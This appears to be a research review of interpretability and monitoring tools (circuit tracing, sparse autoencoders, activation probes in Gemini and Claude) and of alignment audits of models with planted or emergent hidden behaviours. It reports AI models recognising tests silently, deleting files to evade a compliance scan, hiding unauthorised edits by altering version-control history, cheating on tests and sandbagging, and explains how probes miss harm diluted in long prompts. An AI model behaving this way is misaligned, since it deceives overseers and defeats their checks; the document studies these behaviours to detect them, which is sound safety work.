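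One proposal is to explain how strongly an attention head attends from one token to another using pairs of features, one at each token. With about 100 active features at each token, that makes roughly 10,000 feature pairs for every two tokens and every attention head. Several heads may also perform one function together, so explaining them one at a time could be misleading.

Researchers have made some progress on particular behaviours, such as line breaking, which Gurnee and colleagues studied in the same model. Parameter decomposition can also cover attention. Neither approach can yet fill in the missing part of an attribution graph for model behaviour in general.

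Error terms also limit tracing, especially on unusual inputs. In one test, a user used scrambled spelling and capitals to ask Haiku for password-stealing software, and Haiku refused. Almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what caused the refusal. Attackers often write unusual text on purpose, so tracing may fail on the inputs that matter most for security.

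### Checks against known mechanisms

Researchers can test the method on a circuit they have already worked out by other means. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* did this with GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number greater than 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien found neurons that suppress earlier years and promote later ones.

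Goodfire's cross-layer transcoder had about 590,000 features, and its replacement model reached 59% token accuracy. Many of the influential features did concern larger numbers, and finding them took much less manual work than in the original study. New results included a feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones and also responds to contrasts such as "pros and cons".

But the overall results were less clear than the original ones. One of the most influential features mainly promoted years above 60, with no clear dependence on the starting year. Another had an effect only when the starting year was 11, more like an entry in a lookup table than a comparison. A third, ranked 14th of 137, promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

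The replication's design may explain some of this. Goodfire chose its features using one prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues combined many, and Goodfire measured each feature's effect without accounting for interactions with other features. The original account may also be incomplete. The replication therefore gives more support to the claim that tracing finds relevant features than to the claim that it recovers the mechanism.

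More such checks are now possible. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, hosts a joint report on replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode. PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* describes a free software library that builds graphs from existing transcoders and lets users test the graphs by changing features. Training a new transcoder is still expensive for a small group. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it takes about 210 hours on one H100 GPU for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version.

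### No common test of faithfulness

Researchers measure faithfulness in different ways, and the results aren't interchangeable. In 2026, Arora and colleagues scored neuron circuits on whether they were sufficient for the behaviour. Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the original model and its replacement work alike internally by comparing how they respond to the same change. A circuit could pass the first test and fail the second, as the toy model on LessWrong suggests.

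Miller and others found that, even within one kind of test, faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in how researchers ablate the rest of the model. Ameisen and colleagues, who cite this finding, describe many of their own measures as new and call for better automatic ones.

These studies share no standard test, and the 2026 work on neurons didn't adopt the measures Anthropic had proposed a year earlier. A developer who reports that a circuit is "faithful" therefore has to specify what was changed, what was held fixed and what was compared. Toy models with known circuits could provide a shared minimum standard, since a method that gets those circuits wrong is hard to trust on Claude. Passing such a test would be weaker evidence than failing it, because a commercial model may compute in ways that no toy model does.

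## Detecting harmful behaviour with features and with simpler probes

A developer can detect requests for malware without a faithful account of the model's computation. They need only a number inside the model that is high for those requests and low for others. The activation of a feature labelled "malware" could be that number, but the developer could also train a probe on the raw activations, using examples of harmful and harmless requests. Since the probe doesn't require a dictionary, a dictionary is worth the extra work here only if it works better than the probe.

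A linear probe computes

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b),$$

where **x** is the activation and σ turns the weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1. An SAE computes a feature's strength in almost the same way. The main difference is how training chooses the weights **w**. A probe's weights separate the labelled examples as well as possible, while an SAE's weights help to rebuild activations. We would therefore expect a probe to win on text similar to its training examples. Researchers hoped that features would win on unfamiliar text.

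### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test of whether features help detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They reasoned that a probe can use any direction in the activations, so it may pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A classifier limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to do so.

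The team trained on about 4,000 prompts, with harmful requests from one public dataset and harmless ones from another. Some of the harmful prompts included text meant to get past the model's safety training. Some of the harmless ones contained alarming text but asked only for a word count. Another 3,850 prompts came from other datasets and used kinds of disguise that the training set lacked.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, with an AUROC above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single feature from the original dictionaries couldn't fit the training examples. A combination of about 20 features could, and it also worked on new prompts of the same kind, but it did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. The team had predicted the opposite. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

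One further experiment suggests part of the reason. The team trained linear probes on the activations as rebuilt by the SAE. Compared with probes on the original activations, these lost about 0.002 of AUROC on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had apparently discarded information that matters for recognising harmful intent in a new setting. The team also thought that harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or that the dictionary might represent accidental patterns just as well as the real signal. (Absorption, which leaves gaps in general features, is another known problem for single-feature detectors.)

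The team then gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in it. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that a single task would not justify this, but other groups had found similar results for steering and for removing knowledge from models. The team kept SAEs as one tool among several, and Google DeepMind still released *Gemma Scope 2* that December.

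### A comparison on 113 datasets

Harmful intent might just be a concept that SAEs capture poorly. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) covered a much wider range of concepts, with 113 yes-or-no tasks such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline made the front page. They ran their main experiments on Gemma 2 9B and repeated the core ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

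They asked whether SAEs add anything for someone who already has good alternatives. They imagined a practitioner with five standard methods for classifying raw activations, from logistic regression (the linear probe above) to small neural networks. For each task, the practitioner picks the method that does best on validation data, and that method is then scored on separate test data. The researchers repeated this with SAE probes added to the options. Choosing on validation data prevents the common mistake of trying many SAEs and reporting whichever happens to do best on the test data.

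With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways that should have favoured features, by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one class as rare as 5%, or randomly mislabelling up to half of the examples. SAEs did not help on average in any of these conditions. On eight tasks where the test data differed in kind from the training data, SAE probes often generalised worse than logistic regression.

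One of those eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A feature that seemed to represent living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences, but only 0.64 after translation into French, because it was inactive on the French phrase. A developer who tested the feature only in English would not have discovered this failure. Other features can work in several languages, as Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature did.

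Anthropic researchers reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in 2024, on one dataset about biology. They used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the Anthropic approach on 60 tasks, SAE probes won 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% with the last token alone. They then improved the baseline with a probe that learns which tokens to pay attention to, and the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* reports that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once the researchers had worked equally hard on the alternative.

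This is a reason to be cautious about results that lack a probe baseline. *Qwen-Scope*, for example, uses a few features to detect toxic text in several languages, with no further training once the features are selected. This is convenient for anyone who already has the dictionary, and it is easy to see which features caused an alarm. But a good score for the features doesn't show that a probe would have done worse.

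### Discovery instead of detection

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept these results but think SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to acting on known ones. Detection and steering both start with a known concept, and SAEs are at a disadvantage there because they lose some of the information in the activations. In other tasks, the researcher is looking for the concept. For example, a researcher might have thousands of news headlines and want to know what makes people click on them. SAE features provide a long list of candidate concepts, from which the researcher can select those that predict clicks and have a language model describe them. In work they cite, this method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly.

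An imperfect feature is also less of a problem when a researcher doesn't yet know what distinguishes two sets of texts. The "living room" feature is a poor detector because it misses French, but it could still lead the researcher to suspect that living rooms are the difference. The researcher could then search for the phrase in any language without using the feature again.

Google DeepMind's project offers a more realistic test. The team inspected the features that best separated its harmful and harmless prompts, and found that one seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting punctuation. The team removed this and similar differences before running the comparison. Nobody had thought to look for question marks, so inspecting the features led to a real discovery, and the linear probe presumably benefited from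 it too.

But a dictionary may not have been necessary to find the flaw. Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar one in a dataset of human and AI-written text. The AI-written examples were more likely to end in a full stop, so a feature for punctuation could separate the two classes with an AUROC of 0.82. When the researchers ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it too was most active on punctuation. So the case for dictionaries is stronger for discovery than for detection, but it still needs comparisons with simpler methods. In principle, a dictionary can also list separately the patterns that a probe may mix into a single direction.

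Comparing a probe with SAE features can also raise doubts that the probe's accuracy alone would not. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a probe on the small Gemma 3 1B model distinguishes test prompts from prompts typical of real use. No SAE feature had a cosine similarity above 0.20 to the probe's direction, and most of the features that differed strongly between the two kinds of prompt concerned formatting. The SAE may lack a feature for being tested, or the probe may rely partly on formatting.

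### Probes in Gemini

The linear probe's success surprised Google DeepMind's team as much as the SAEs' failure did, and they suggested using such probes for monitoring that takes little compute. In January 2026, Kramár, Engels and colleagues reported in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their work had informed probes now running in public versions of Gemini. Their experiments used Gemini 2.5 Flash and focused on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks.

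Probes are attractive mainly because they cost little to run. They use activations that the model has already computed. The usual alternative is to have a second language model read every prompt, which can double the cost of serving a user if the second model is about as capable as the first. The best probes made about as few errors as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

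Long prompts were the harder problem. The researchers trained on short prompts and then tested on prompts with hundreds of thousands of tokens of code. Some of these long prompts also contained a harmful request.

| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary coding prompts | False alarms, harmless security questions | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.1% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
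| Attention probe | 0.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Probe using the highest-scoring short window | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

Averaging causes the failure in the first row. Suppose a probe gives each token of a harmful request a score of 4 and each token of ordinary code a score of −2. A request of 100 tokens averages 4 by itself, but if it is placed inside 900,000 tokens of code, the whole input averages almost exactly −2. The probe in the third row instead computes a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest, so the code no longer dilutes the request.

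Taking the highest score can cause false alarms, because a longer text has more chances to produce a high score by accident. One variant that used the highest-scoring individual tokens flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Training an attention probe directly on long prompts also solved the problem, but made training 22 times as expensive.

No monitor was best on every kind of input. The probe with the short window missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The best results came from using the probe's classification when its confidence was high and sending the other 8% of prompts to Flash. This combination made fewer errors than either monitor alone, although these estimates are very uncertain.

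### Probes at Anthropic

Anthropic's first system of this kind used only language models as monitors. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude and made it refuse an extra 0.38% of conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that begins with a linear probe. The new system covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it monitors both the user's prompts and Claude's replies.

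The probe takes little compute. The researchers calculate that for a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, a linear probe that reads every layer needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

This probe also has to cope with harm that takes up only part of a text. The training labels apply to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange often has a harmless beginning. An ordinary loss would penalise the probe for giving that beginning a low score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the loss on each token by

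$$w_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{z_s}},$$

where *z* is the probe's score, averaged over the latest 16 tokens. A token with a score of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4. The probe can then treat the harmless beginning as harmless at almost no cost, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless exchange counts heavily.

If the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. This works well partly because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Combining two language-model classifiers helped less because they agreed with each other more.

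Anthropic ran the system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05%. The full system used about a fortieth of the compute of an earlier version that checked everything with a language model. In about 1,700 hours of trying to break it, testers found one serious weakness, but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. Determined attackers can still evade monitors of a model's internal states.

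Developers have since used probes with stronger models. *Section 3: Cyber*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists probe classifiers among the safeguards against cyberattacks. NeuralTrust, an AI security company, reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, uses the same two-stage arrangement, in which a probe checks all traffic and a language model reviews flagged conversations. The designs that Google DeepMind and Anthropic published in January 2026 both use raw activations, with no feature dictionary.

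### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor with a low false-alarm rate can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. If a fraction *h* of conversations are harmful, the monitor catches a share *s* of them, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, then

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{s\,h}{s\,h + f\,(1-h)}.$$

Suppose 100 out of a million conversations are harmful. A probe catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. A second check then catches 90% of the harmful conversations that reach it and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

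| | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Probe, then second check | 81 | 100 | 45% |

The second check removes 99% of the false alarms and reads only about 1% of the conversations. It also misses nine of the harmful ones. A developer can reduce such losses by lowering the probe's threshold, because a false alarm at the first stage uses some compute but doesn't block anyone. This is why Anthropic's probe can send 5.5% of traffic to a second check.

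The example assumes that the second check is no more likely to flag the probe's false alarms than any other harmless text. In practice, those false alarms are likely to be difficult cases, such as a chemistry student's homework. If the second check wrongly flagged 10% of them, 1,000 false alarms would remain and only 7% of flags would be correct. A second check is therefore especially valuable if it makes different mistakes from the probe.

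Anthropic's system flagged 0.05% of traffic, or 500 exchanges per million. This is not a false-alarm rate, because some of those exchanges may have been harmful. If, hypothetically, ten exchanges in a million were harmful, at most 2% of the flags could be correct.

AUROC can hide this problem. A monitor that ranked 0.1% of harmless conversations above every harmful one, and ranked everything else correctly, would have an AUROC of 0.999, about the same as Google DeepMind's linear probe. In the million conversations above, a reviewer who started with the highest scores would read about 1,000 harmless ones before reaching the first harmful one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) treats a good ranking and a reliable alarm as separate claims. It cites a monitor for AI agents that had an AUROC of 0.94 but could make the agents succeed less often when its alarms led to interventions.

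A probe's threshold can also become unreliable after release. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) found that ordinary model updates changed how often a fixed threshold gave false alarms, while AUROC, which measures how well the probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, hardly changed. Checking AUROC after an update therefore missed most of these failures. Estimating the false-alarm rate on a trusted set of harmless prompts caught most of the damaging updates.

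*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) similarly reports that, across four model families, probes trained on a base model to detect harmful requests ranked prompts about as well in two of its successors, even though the relevant direction had rotated by up to 35 degrees. But a threshold set on one dataset didn't work on another, and the probes flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Developers therefore need to measure false alarms on their own traffic, and again after each update.

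### Why deception is harder than a topic

Deception is harder to label than a topic such as chemistry, which readers can usually agree on. People often can't tell from a text whether a model is deceiving them. If a coding agent reports that all tests passed when one had failed, it may have lied, misread the output or never looked at it. The right label depends on what the model believed and intended, which is what the probe is supposed to reveal.

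Researchers often avoid this difficulty by telling a model to lie, or to play a character who does. *Rift* (2026) found that a probe trained on such lies in one small model could detect them in models from two other families, and that the signal also carried over between languages. But a model that lies on instruction is also doing what it was told, so a probe trained on these examples may partly detect role-play and could miss a lie that nobody asked for. *Rift* acknowledges that its lies were instructed rather than spontaneous.

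Some of the weakness comes from narrow training data. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that probes trained in the standard way on Gemma 3 models with 1 billion to 27 billion parameters were fragile. Training them on a wider variety of styles raised their average AUROC on unseen styles to about 0.98. This is encouraging, but a new style of lying is a smaller change than the shift from lying on request to lying spontaneously.

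Deception may also be several different things. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained separate probes for different kinds of deception. In 8 of 16 cases, the probe trained for a given kind was among the three best at detecting it. Many probes detected evasion, hoaxes and forgery well, which suggests that part of the signal is common to all deception. The tests covered conversations and questions, so they don't show how well the probes would work on agents that plan and use tools.

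*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) discusses what would have to be true of models for a detector to work. For example, deceptive behaviour might depend on a shared mechanism. According to the paper, it was mostly true in late 2025 that models carrying out a complicated deception would state their intention in their written reasoning, so a monitor could read the reasoning instead. Probes would matter most if models stopped stating their intention there.

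*Telling FIBS* (October 2026) tested that situation. Its probes for sabotage and unstated deception beat every text monitor that saw only the model's actions, used a fraction of the compute, and didn't need access to the model's written reasoning. They also worked in settings very different from their training data. However, these probes can only be as accurate as the model's beliefs, so they can't catch a model that reports something false that it believes. The paper also warns that false alarms may be a problem in real use, which is likely if sabotage is rare.

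Instead of using role-played examples, a developer could train a probe on the few real cases it has confirmed. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) found that this can work. With one to ten harmful examples, adding many harmless ones generally produced better probes than using equal numbers of each, and larger models needed fewer harmful examples. But a handful of cases is too few to measure how much a probe misses. A probe that detects only 37% of deception would still catch three out of three test cases about 5% of the time.

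## Finding hidden problems before release

A developer who trains a probe has to know what it should detect, but before a release, developers also want to find problems that nobody has thought of. An alignment audit is a search for hidden or unintended behaviour in a model. Auditors can use black-box methods, which rely only on the model's inputs and outputs, or white-box methods, which also read or change its activations.

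Researchers can test auditing methods by planting a problem in a model and asking people or AI agents to find it without telling them what it is. Because the researchers know the answer, they can count how often each method succeeds. Before a real release, nobody knows what problems the model has, so if an audit finds nothing, the model may be fine or the auditors may have missed something. Success with planted problems is good evidence that a method will work in a real audit only if real problems are about as easy to find.

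### A motive hidden on purpose

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game in which four human teams examined a model with a hidden reward-model motive. Three of the teams found the motive, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic later used the same model to test Natural Language Autoencoders.

The game showed that auditors can uncover a motive that a model has learned to conceal. But four teams are too few to compare tools, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the people with AI agents, which can repeat the search many times. Even with many repetitions, a tool may do well only because it happens to suit this one model and this one motive.

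### Fourteen behaviours in 56 models

To compare tools more widely, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. One version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another, given an impossible programming problem, writes code that passes only the known test cases and presents it as a full solution. A third gives Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally.

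The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, either with conversations that demonstrate it or with 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then used a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to confess, producing 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most experiments it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. This is a generous standard, since a real auditor with ten suspicions would still have to work out which one was true.

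| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| The model completes a reply that the auditor has begun | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use activations. In each, a second language model wrote a wide variety of prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, these tools did no better than ordinary chat.

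White-box tools helped mainly with the easiest models, which were trained on documents and with the weaker method against confession. On these models, the five white-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. SAEs helped little on any group.

SAEs did help in one case, a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with SAE features, because features for AI governance and criticism of governments led it to ask about policy. But it succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. The researchers had used this behaviour while developing their tools, so the result may overstate how well SAEs would do on an unfamiliar problem.

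### Evidence that the auditor doesn't use

A tool can find the right evidence without helping the auditor, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. For the model that cheats on programming problems, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats used in programming competitions. The auditing agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and did not test for cheating.

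Extra evidence can distract agents. Some agents received summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program that had already tested the model in many conversations. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents without them, and half of those that read them used their questions to follow up topics Petri had raised, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty did more damage because it often made models report faults they didn't have.

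A more capable agent might make better use of the same evidence, but part of the weakness lies in the tools. The SAE tool read activations from 50 general prompts, and a behaviour that appears only in particular situations may not show up in them. None of the white-box tools helped find the model that flatters Anthropic's researchers. Asking that model to write the user's messages worked very well because it invented users who said they were from Anthropic.

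These results don't show that black-box methods are enough. *Auditing games for sandbagging* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) found that black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities. Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find by examining a model's internals. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model. A problem that develops gradually during ordinary training could be spread more widely through the model.

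### Looking inside Claude Sonnet 4.5

Developers report their tests of a new model in a system card. The 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes a white-box audit, which examines a model's internals. Anthropic believed this was the first such audit of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) before its release.

The researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of a version of the model saved during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They used it to compare an early version with the final model on the same texts, and ranked the features by how much their average activity increased. In several tests of misbehaviour, the ten features with the largest increases included ones for fake or suspicious content, fiction and machine-generated text.

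This suggests that the final model represented the tests as artificial more strongly than the early version did. The best evidence comes from the honeypots, staged scenarios in which Claude could benefit from doing something wrong, because the researchers measured feature activity only on the prompts. In the other tests of misbehaviour they included Claude's replies, which sometimes mention being tested, so the features might only reflect what Claude had just written.

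Interpreting the ranking still required a good deal of judgement. The ten features that increased most on honeypots also included one each for word fragments, colons in a data format and JavaScript code. For the features that Anthropic emphasised, people had replaced the automatically generated labels with their own. The comparison turned up no features for deception or secrecy. Anthropic treated this as inconclusive, which seems right given how much feature dictionaries can miss.

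The team also compared the outputs of the two versions, using a method that exaggerates whatever has changed:

$$\text{amplified logits} = \text{new} + \alpha\,(\text{new} - \text{old}).$$

If a token's logit is 3 in the new model and 1 in the old one, setting α to 1 raises it to 5. Amplifying the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 made Claude identify honeypots as tests more often, and often earlier. In one scenario the amplified version recognised the test, although Sonnet 4.5 itself had not mentioned one. The tendency was therefore already present in Sonnet 4.5's logits, even though it hadn't appeared in the text.

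### Suppressing the representation of a test

Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the 100 honeypots, but in more than 80% of them it said that it was being tested. It may have behaved well because it recognised the tests. To investigate, Anthropic chose 14 directions in activation space that might represent this recognition. Ten were SAE features, including those for fake content, fiction and living in a simulation.

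The other four came from pairs of prompts. For example, the researchers took the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" and subtracted the activation at the end of "The following is a real scenario". They then suppressed one direction **v** at a time by changing the activation at every token:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \alpha\,\mathbf{v},$$

where α sets the strength of the change.

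| Test | Normal model says it is a test | Normal model misbehaves | Model misbehaves with a direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, 100 prompts | over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | up to a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots, suppressing any of the 14 directions made Claude mention tests less often, but suppressing only some of them led to misbehaviour. The 9% is the highest of these results, not a typical one. The researchers had tuned the suppression strengths to make the effects as visible as possible without garbling the text, which is reasonable in an audit looking for the worst case.

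In one honeypot test, Claude plays a company's assistant that has been sharing confidential techniques with students. A compliance scan is about to expose this, and a maintenance window would let Claude delete the files without a record. Claude normally refused to delete them and didn't mention a test. When the researchers suppressed a direction for "testing" as opposed to "conversation", it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. This suggests that Claude had refused partly because it recognized the test without saying so. But Claude also skipped its usual reasoning about whether to delete the files, so the intervention may simply have made it think less carefully.

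Anthropic concluded that awareness of tests explains some but not all of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour. The older Sonnet 4, with no intervention, misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and more than 40% of the sabotage tests. With 100 prompts, the difference between 9% and 11% could easily be chance, but the difference on sabotage is much too large to be chance.

An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppression, and in some cases it misbehaved on honeypots more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic takes this as a sign that later training also improved the model in ways unrelated to recognising tests. But suppression may also have been less complete in the final model. In the earlier version, suppressing almost any single direction reduced mentions of tests to zero. If the final model recognised tests more strongly, suppressing one direction might have left more of that recognition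 intact.

### What the random directions rule out

A strong enough push in any direction might damage a model's judgement. To check this, Anthropic repeated the honeypot experiment with ten SAE features chosen at random and scaled to the same length as the others. Claude mentioned tests somewhat less often, but it never misbehaved. The misbehaviour therefore depended on which direction the researchers suppressed. (The control is less exact for the four directions that came from pairs of prompts, because the researchers didn't scale those to a common length.)

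The random features don't rule out a more specific side effect. The "fake or suspicious content" feature also makes words such as "fraud" more likely, so suppressing it might make Claude worse at noticing wrongdoing as well as tests. Anthropic acknowledges that its directions could mix the two, but considers this less likely because neither the prompts nor the features seem to concern ethics. That argument is less convincing for a feature that makes "fraud" more likely.

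Longer automated audits also leave the question open. In these audits, suppression mostly led Claude to comply with harmful instructions or go along with leading scenarios, and Claude did not start pursuing goals of its own. In one case, Claude managed a mine with instructions to maximise production but to put responsible conduct first. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, it carried on even after learning that toxic run-off had poisoned people in nearby villages. Claude may have stopped suspecting a test, or it may have become less alert to harm. Suppressing features for fraud or danger that are unrelated to tests would be a stricter control.

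Anthropic also looked for the effect without altering the model's activations. The researchers collected 1,000 replies from the earlier version, ten for each honeypot, and excluded those that mentioned a test. In the remaining replies, the activity of the four features they had singled out predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on an intervention, but the features explained only a small part of the variation.

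These results don't show how Claude acts when nobody is testing it, because the scenario is staged and the activations are altered. Claude might also mention tests less but still suspect one in a way that the suppressed direction doesn't affect. Even if the suspicion were fully suppressed, the results would only show how Claude responds to these particular temptations, which may be rare in real use. The 9% could therefore be well above or well below the rate at which an unsuspecting Claude would misbehave.

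Researchers could learn more about the method from models whose behaviour outside evaluations they already know. Hua describes training models to act differently in evaluations. Researchers can suppress such a model's awareness of being evaluated and check whether it then behaves as it was trained to behave elsewhere. But a difference that researchers train in deliberately may be simpler, and so easier to switch off, than one that arises during ordinary training.

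### Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic (2026) used activation oracles and attribution graphs alongside SAE features to examine Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Its internal methods also helped trace replies in the wrong language to flawed training data. According to system card extracts quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. An auditor who discarded only the runs in which the model mentioned a test would therefore keep many in which it had recognised one.

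The investigation of Claude Mythos Preview two months later went much further. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model includes large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning and studies of destructive actions and attempts to cover up wrongdoing. According to hugobowne's *White-Box Interpretability*, the SAE took its input from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, and the researchers used gradients to find which features influenced an action. The features had labels such as "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

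In *Section 4a*, hugobowne reports that white-box evidence indicated the model internally represented the possibility of being in a test, without saying so, in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit. It sometimes also represented how a grader would score its work, and even how to disguise what it was doing. Its written reasoning mentioned none of this, so a developer who relied on that reasoning would have missed it. The 29% figure depends on how accurately the method reads the model's activations.

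In fewer than one in 100,000 interactions, early versions of Mythos Preview appeared to knowingly break a rule and then hide the violation. In one case, described by kenhuangus, the model found a way to edit files it wasn't allowed to change, then altered the version-control software so the edits wouldn't appear in the history. Features for concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during the relevant reasoning.

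The model's behaviour had already revealed the problem in this case, so the features didn't uncover it. They do help show whether the model hid its edits deliberately or through a clumsy workaround, which is hard to tell from a log. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a feature for concealment may also be active when a model merely recognises that an action would look like concealment.

Anthropic decided not to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it attributes this to the model's ability to find and exploit security flaws, not to anything found in its activations. Concern about the model's general capabilities led the company, for the first time, to hold a 24-hour alignment review before allowing early versions into widespread internal use, and the model passed.

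### From Claude Opus 4.7 to Claude Opus 5.5

Claude Opus 4.7, which followed later that April, is the clearest case of a worrying internal result that didn't stop a release. According to allthings.how, fewer than 1% of transcripts from the model's ordinary behavioural audit mentioned evaluation. But suppressing the model's representation of being tested increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic said the finding needed more work and released the model without fully resolving it.

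When suppression changes behaviour this much, a good score in the ordinary audit is weaker evidence about behaviour outside it, even if Opus 4.7 is well behaved in practice. But the larger increase could also be a side effect of the suppression, so it doesn't prove that Opus 4.7 is more deceptive in real use than earlier models.

Similar findings continued through the summer. Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and Anthropic reported that its internal analyses showed that the model was aware these actions were transgressive. Clearer instructions can help a model that misunderstands a rule, but they may not stop one that knowingly breaks it. Anthropic also reported that Mythos 5, like Opus 4.8 before it, often recognised tests or reasoned about grading, sometimes without saying so. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic found that open statements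 about being tested were significantly more common than in earlier models.

In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. By the time of Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", which it attributes to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Several months of internal evidence that models recognized tests without saying so had not changed the official estimate, but models' behavior in those incidents did. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, does list as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes.

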